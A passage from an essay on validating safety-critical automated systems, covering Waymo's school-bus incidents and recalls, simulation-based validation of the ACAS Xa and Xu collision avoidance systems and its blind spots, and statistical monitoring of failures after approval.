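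At least one of the later incidents seems to have had a different cause. According to the US accident investigation board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January 2026. It then asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

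The number of failure modes depends on how engineers sort the incidents. If they sort by outcome, the cars have one mode, "passes a stopped school bus", and the January incident is another case of it. If they sort by mechanism, a wrong conclusion about blocking the bus and a wrong answer from an assistant are separate modes, and fixing one might not affect the other. The causes of the other incidents after the fix are not yet known, so it is too early to tell whether the fix failed or the recall described only part of the problem.

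The Austin school district proposed a much cruder description. It asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children usually get on and off buses, and Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had done so. This rule covers far more safe driving than dangerous driving, so its precision is very low. But it would cover most encounters with stopped school buses, including the one in January, whatever mechanism caused the failure. The software fix targeted a particular mechanism, so it could work only to the extent that engineers had identified the right one.

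Waymo has said that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is some evidence of improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and some violations may not have led to citations.

### Thirty billion flight hours and what they leave out

ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for conventional crewed aircraft, was tested on far more experience in simulation than Waymo's cars have on the road. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares it with the older TCAS in simulated close encounters that represent about thirty billion flight hours. When pilots followed the advice, ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer, and it gave about 60% fewer alerts. The report recommends accepting the system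 for European operations.

Thirty billion hours is ten times the three billion failure-free hours that the strictest aviation target would require. But the encounters came from a statistical model based on about 12 million hours of radar data, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The model can combine the patterns in those data in new ways, but it is unlikely to include rare patterns that the radar never recorded. A kind of encounter that happens on average once in 12 million hours has a 37% chance of being missing from that much data, and simulating more encounters from the same model does not reduce that chance.

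EUROCONTROL did not explicitly model future operations, so it recommends monitoring ACAS Xa in service for "unknown risks present in future operations but absent from encounters used" in the validation. These risks could include rare encounters that the radar missed and changes in air traffic since the recordings.

Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* identifies variables that validations of aircraft collision avoidance systems usually treat too simply. These validations typically assume that pilots react after a fixed delay, and add altimeter errors to the results after the simulation. But a small measurement error can change the system's advice, which changes the pilots' manoeuvres and then the next advice. When Stroeve included varied pilot responses and altimeter errors in the simulation itself, near collisions were often more likely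 than in the usual calculation. Differences in how pilots responded mattered much more than the choice between ACAS Xa and TCAS.

The usual calculation underestimated the risk more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. Stroeve suggests that designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to their test models, since they repeatedly adjusted its penalties to improve the simulated results. He recommends that authorities use different models for approval. A statistical bound on a failure description likewise requires fresh tests.

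Tests miss some failures because nobody has defined them as failures. Stroeve also simulated ACAS Xu, a drone version that can advise turns. In one encounter, two drones approached each other at an angle of 45 degrees, and one of them followed the system's guidance to stay well clear. It kept turning away and back again without ever getting past the other. The drones stayed 1.4 km apart, so the encounter would be a success if judged only by near collisions, even though the drone could not continue to its destination.

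### Monitoring after approval

Only monitoring in service can reveal all four kinds of unseen failure, because it observes the current system in its actual surroundings. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to define a process for field monitoring, which can include checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate.

A failure description makes this monitoring more informative because engineers can check whether each failure began inside the described region. If it did, the restriction or fallback did not work as planned. Otherwise, the failure counts towards the residual failure rate. Suppose the certified failure rate outside the region is at most 0.1%. Engineers should then expect no more than 10 failures on average in 10,000 runs there. If the true rate were within that limit, 16 or more failures would occur less than 5% of the time,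 so seeing that many would be good reason to withdraw the certificate. One severe failure of a new mode may justify acting much sooner.

Operational failures are also the right data for the Good–Turing estimate, as long as engineers detect them reliably and the system does not change while they collect the data. Frequent software releases make the second condition hard to meet, because each release changes the system. Engineers can count failures separately for each release, but then each count is small.

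The main drawback of monitoring is that someone may be hurt before the engineers learn anything. Monitoring works best for failures that are frequent and usually harmless, as the school-bus violations were. It cannot confirm within a reasonable time a rate of one catastrophe in a billion hours.

When monitoring reveals a new condition, engineers can restrict the system before they understand the failure well enough to fix it. Waymo did this twice in 2026. According to NHTSA, Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. NHTSA describes another recall in which Waymo restricted motorway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones and continue at speed.
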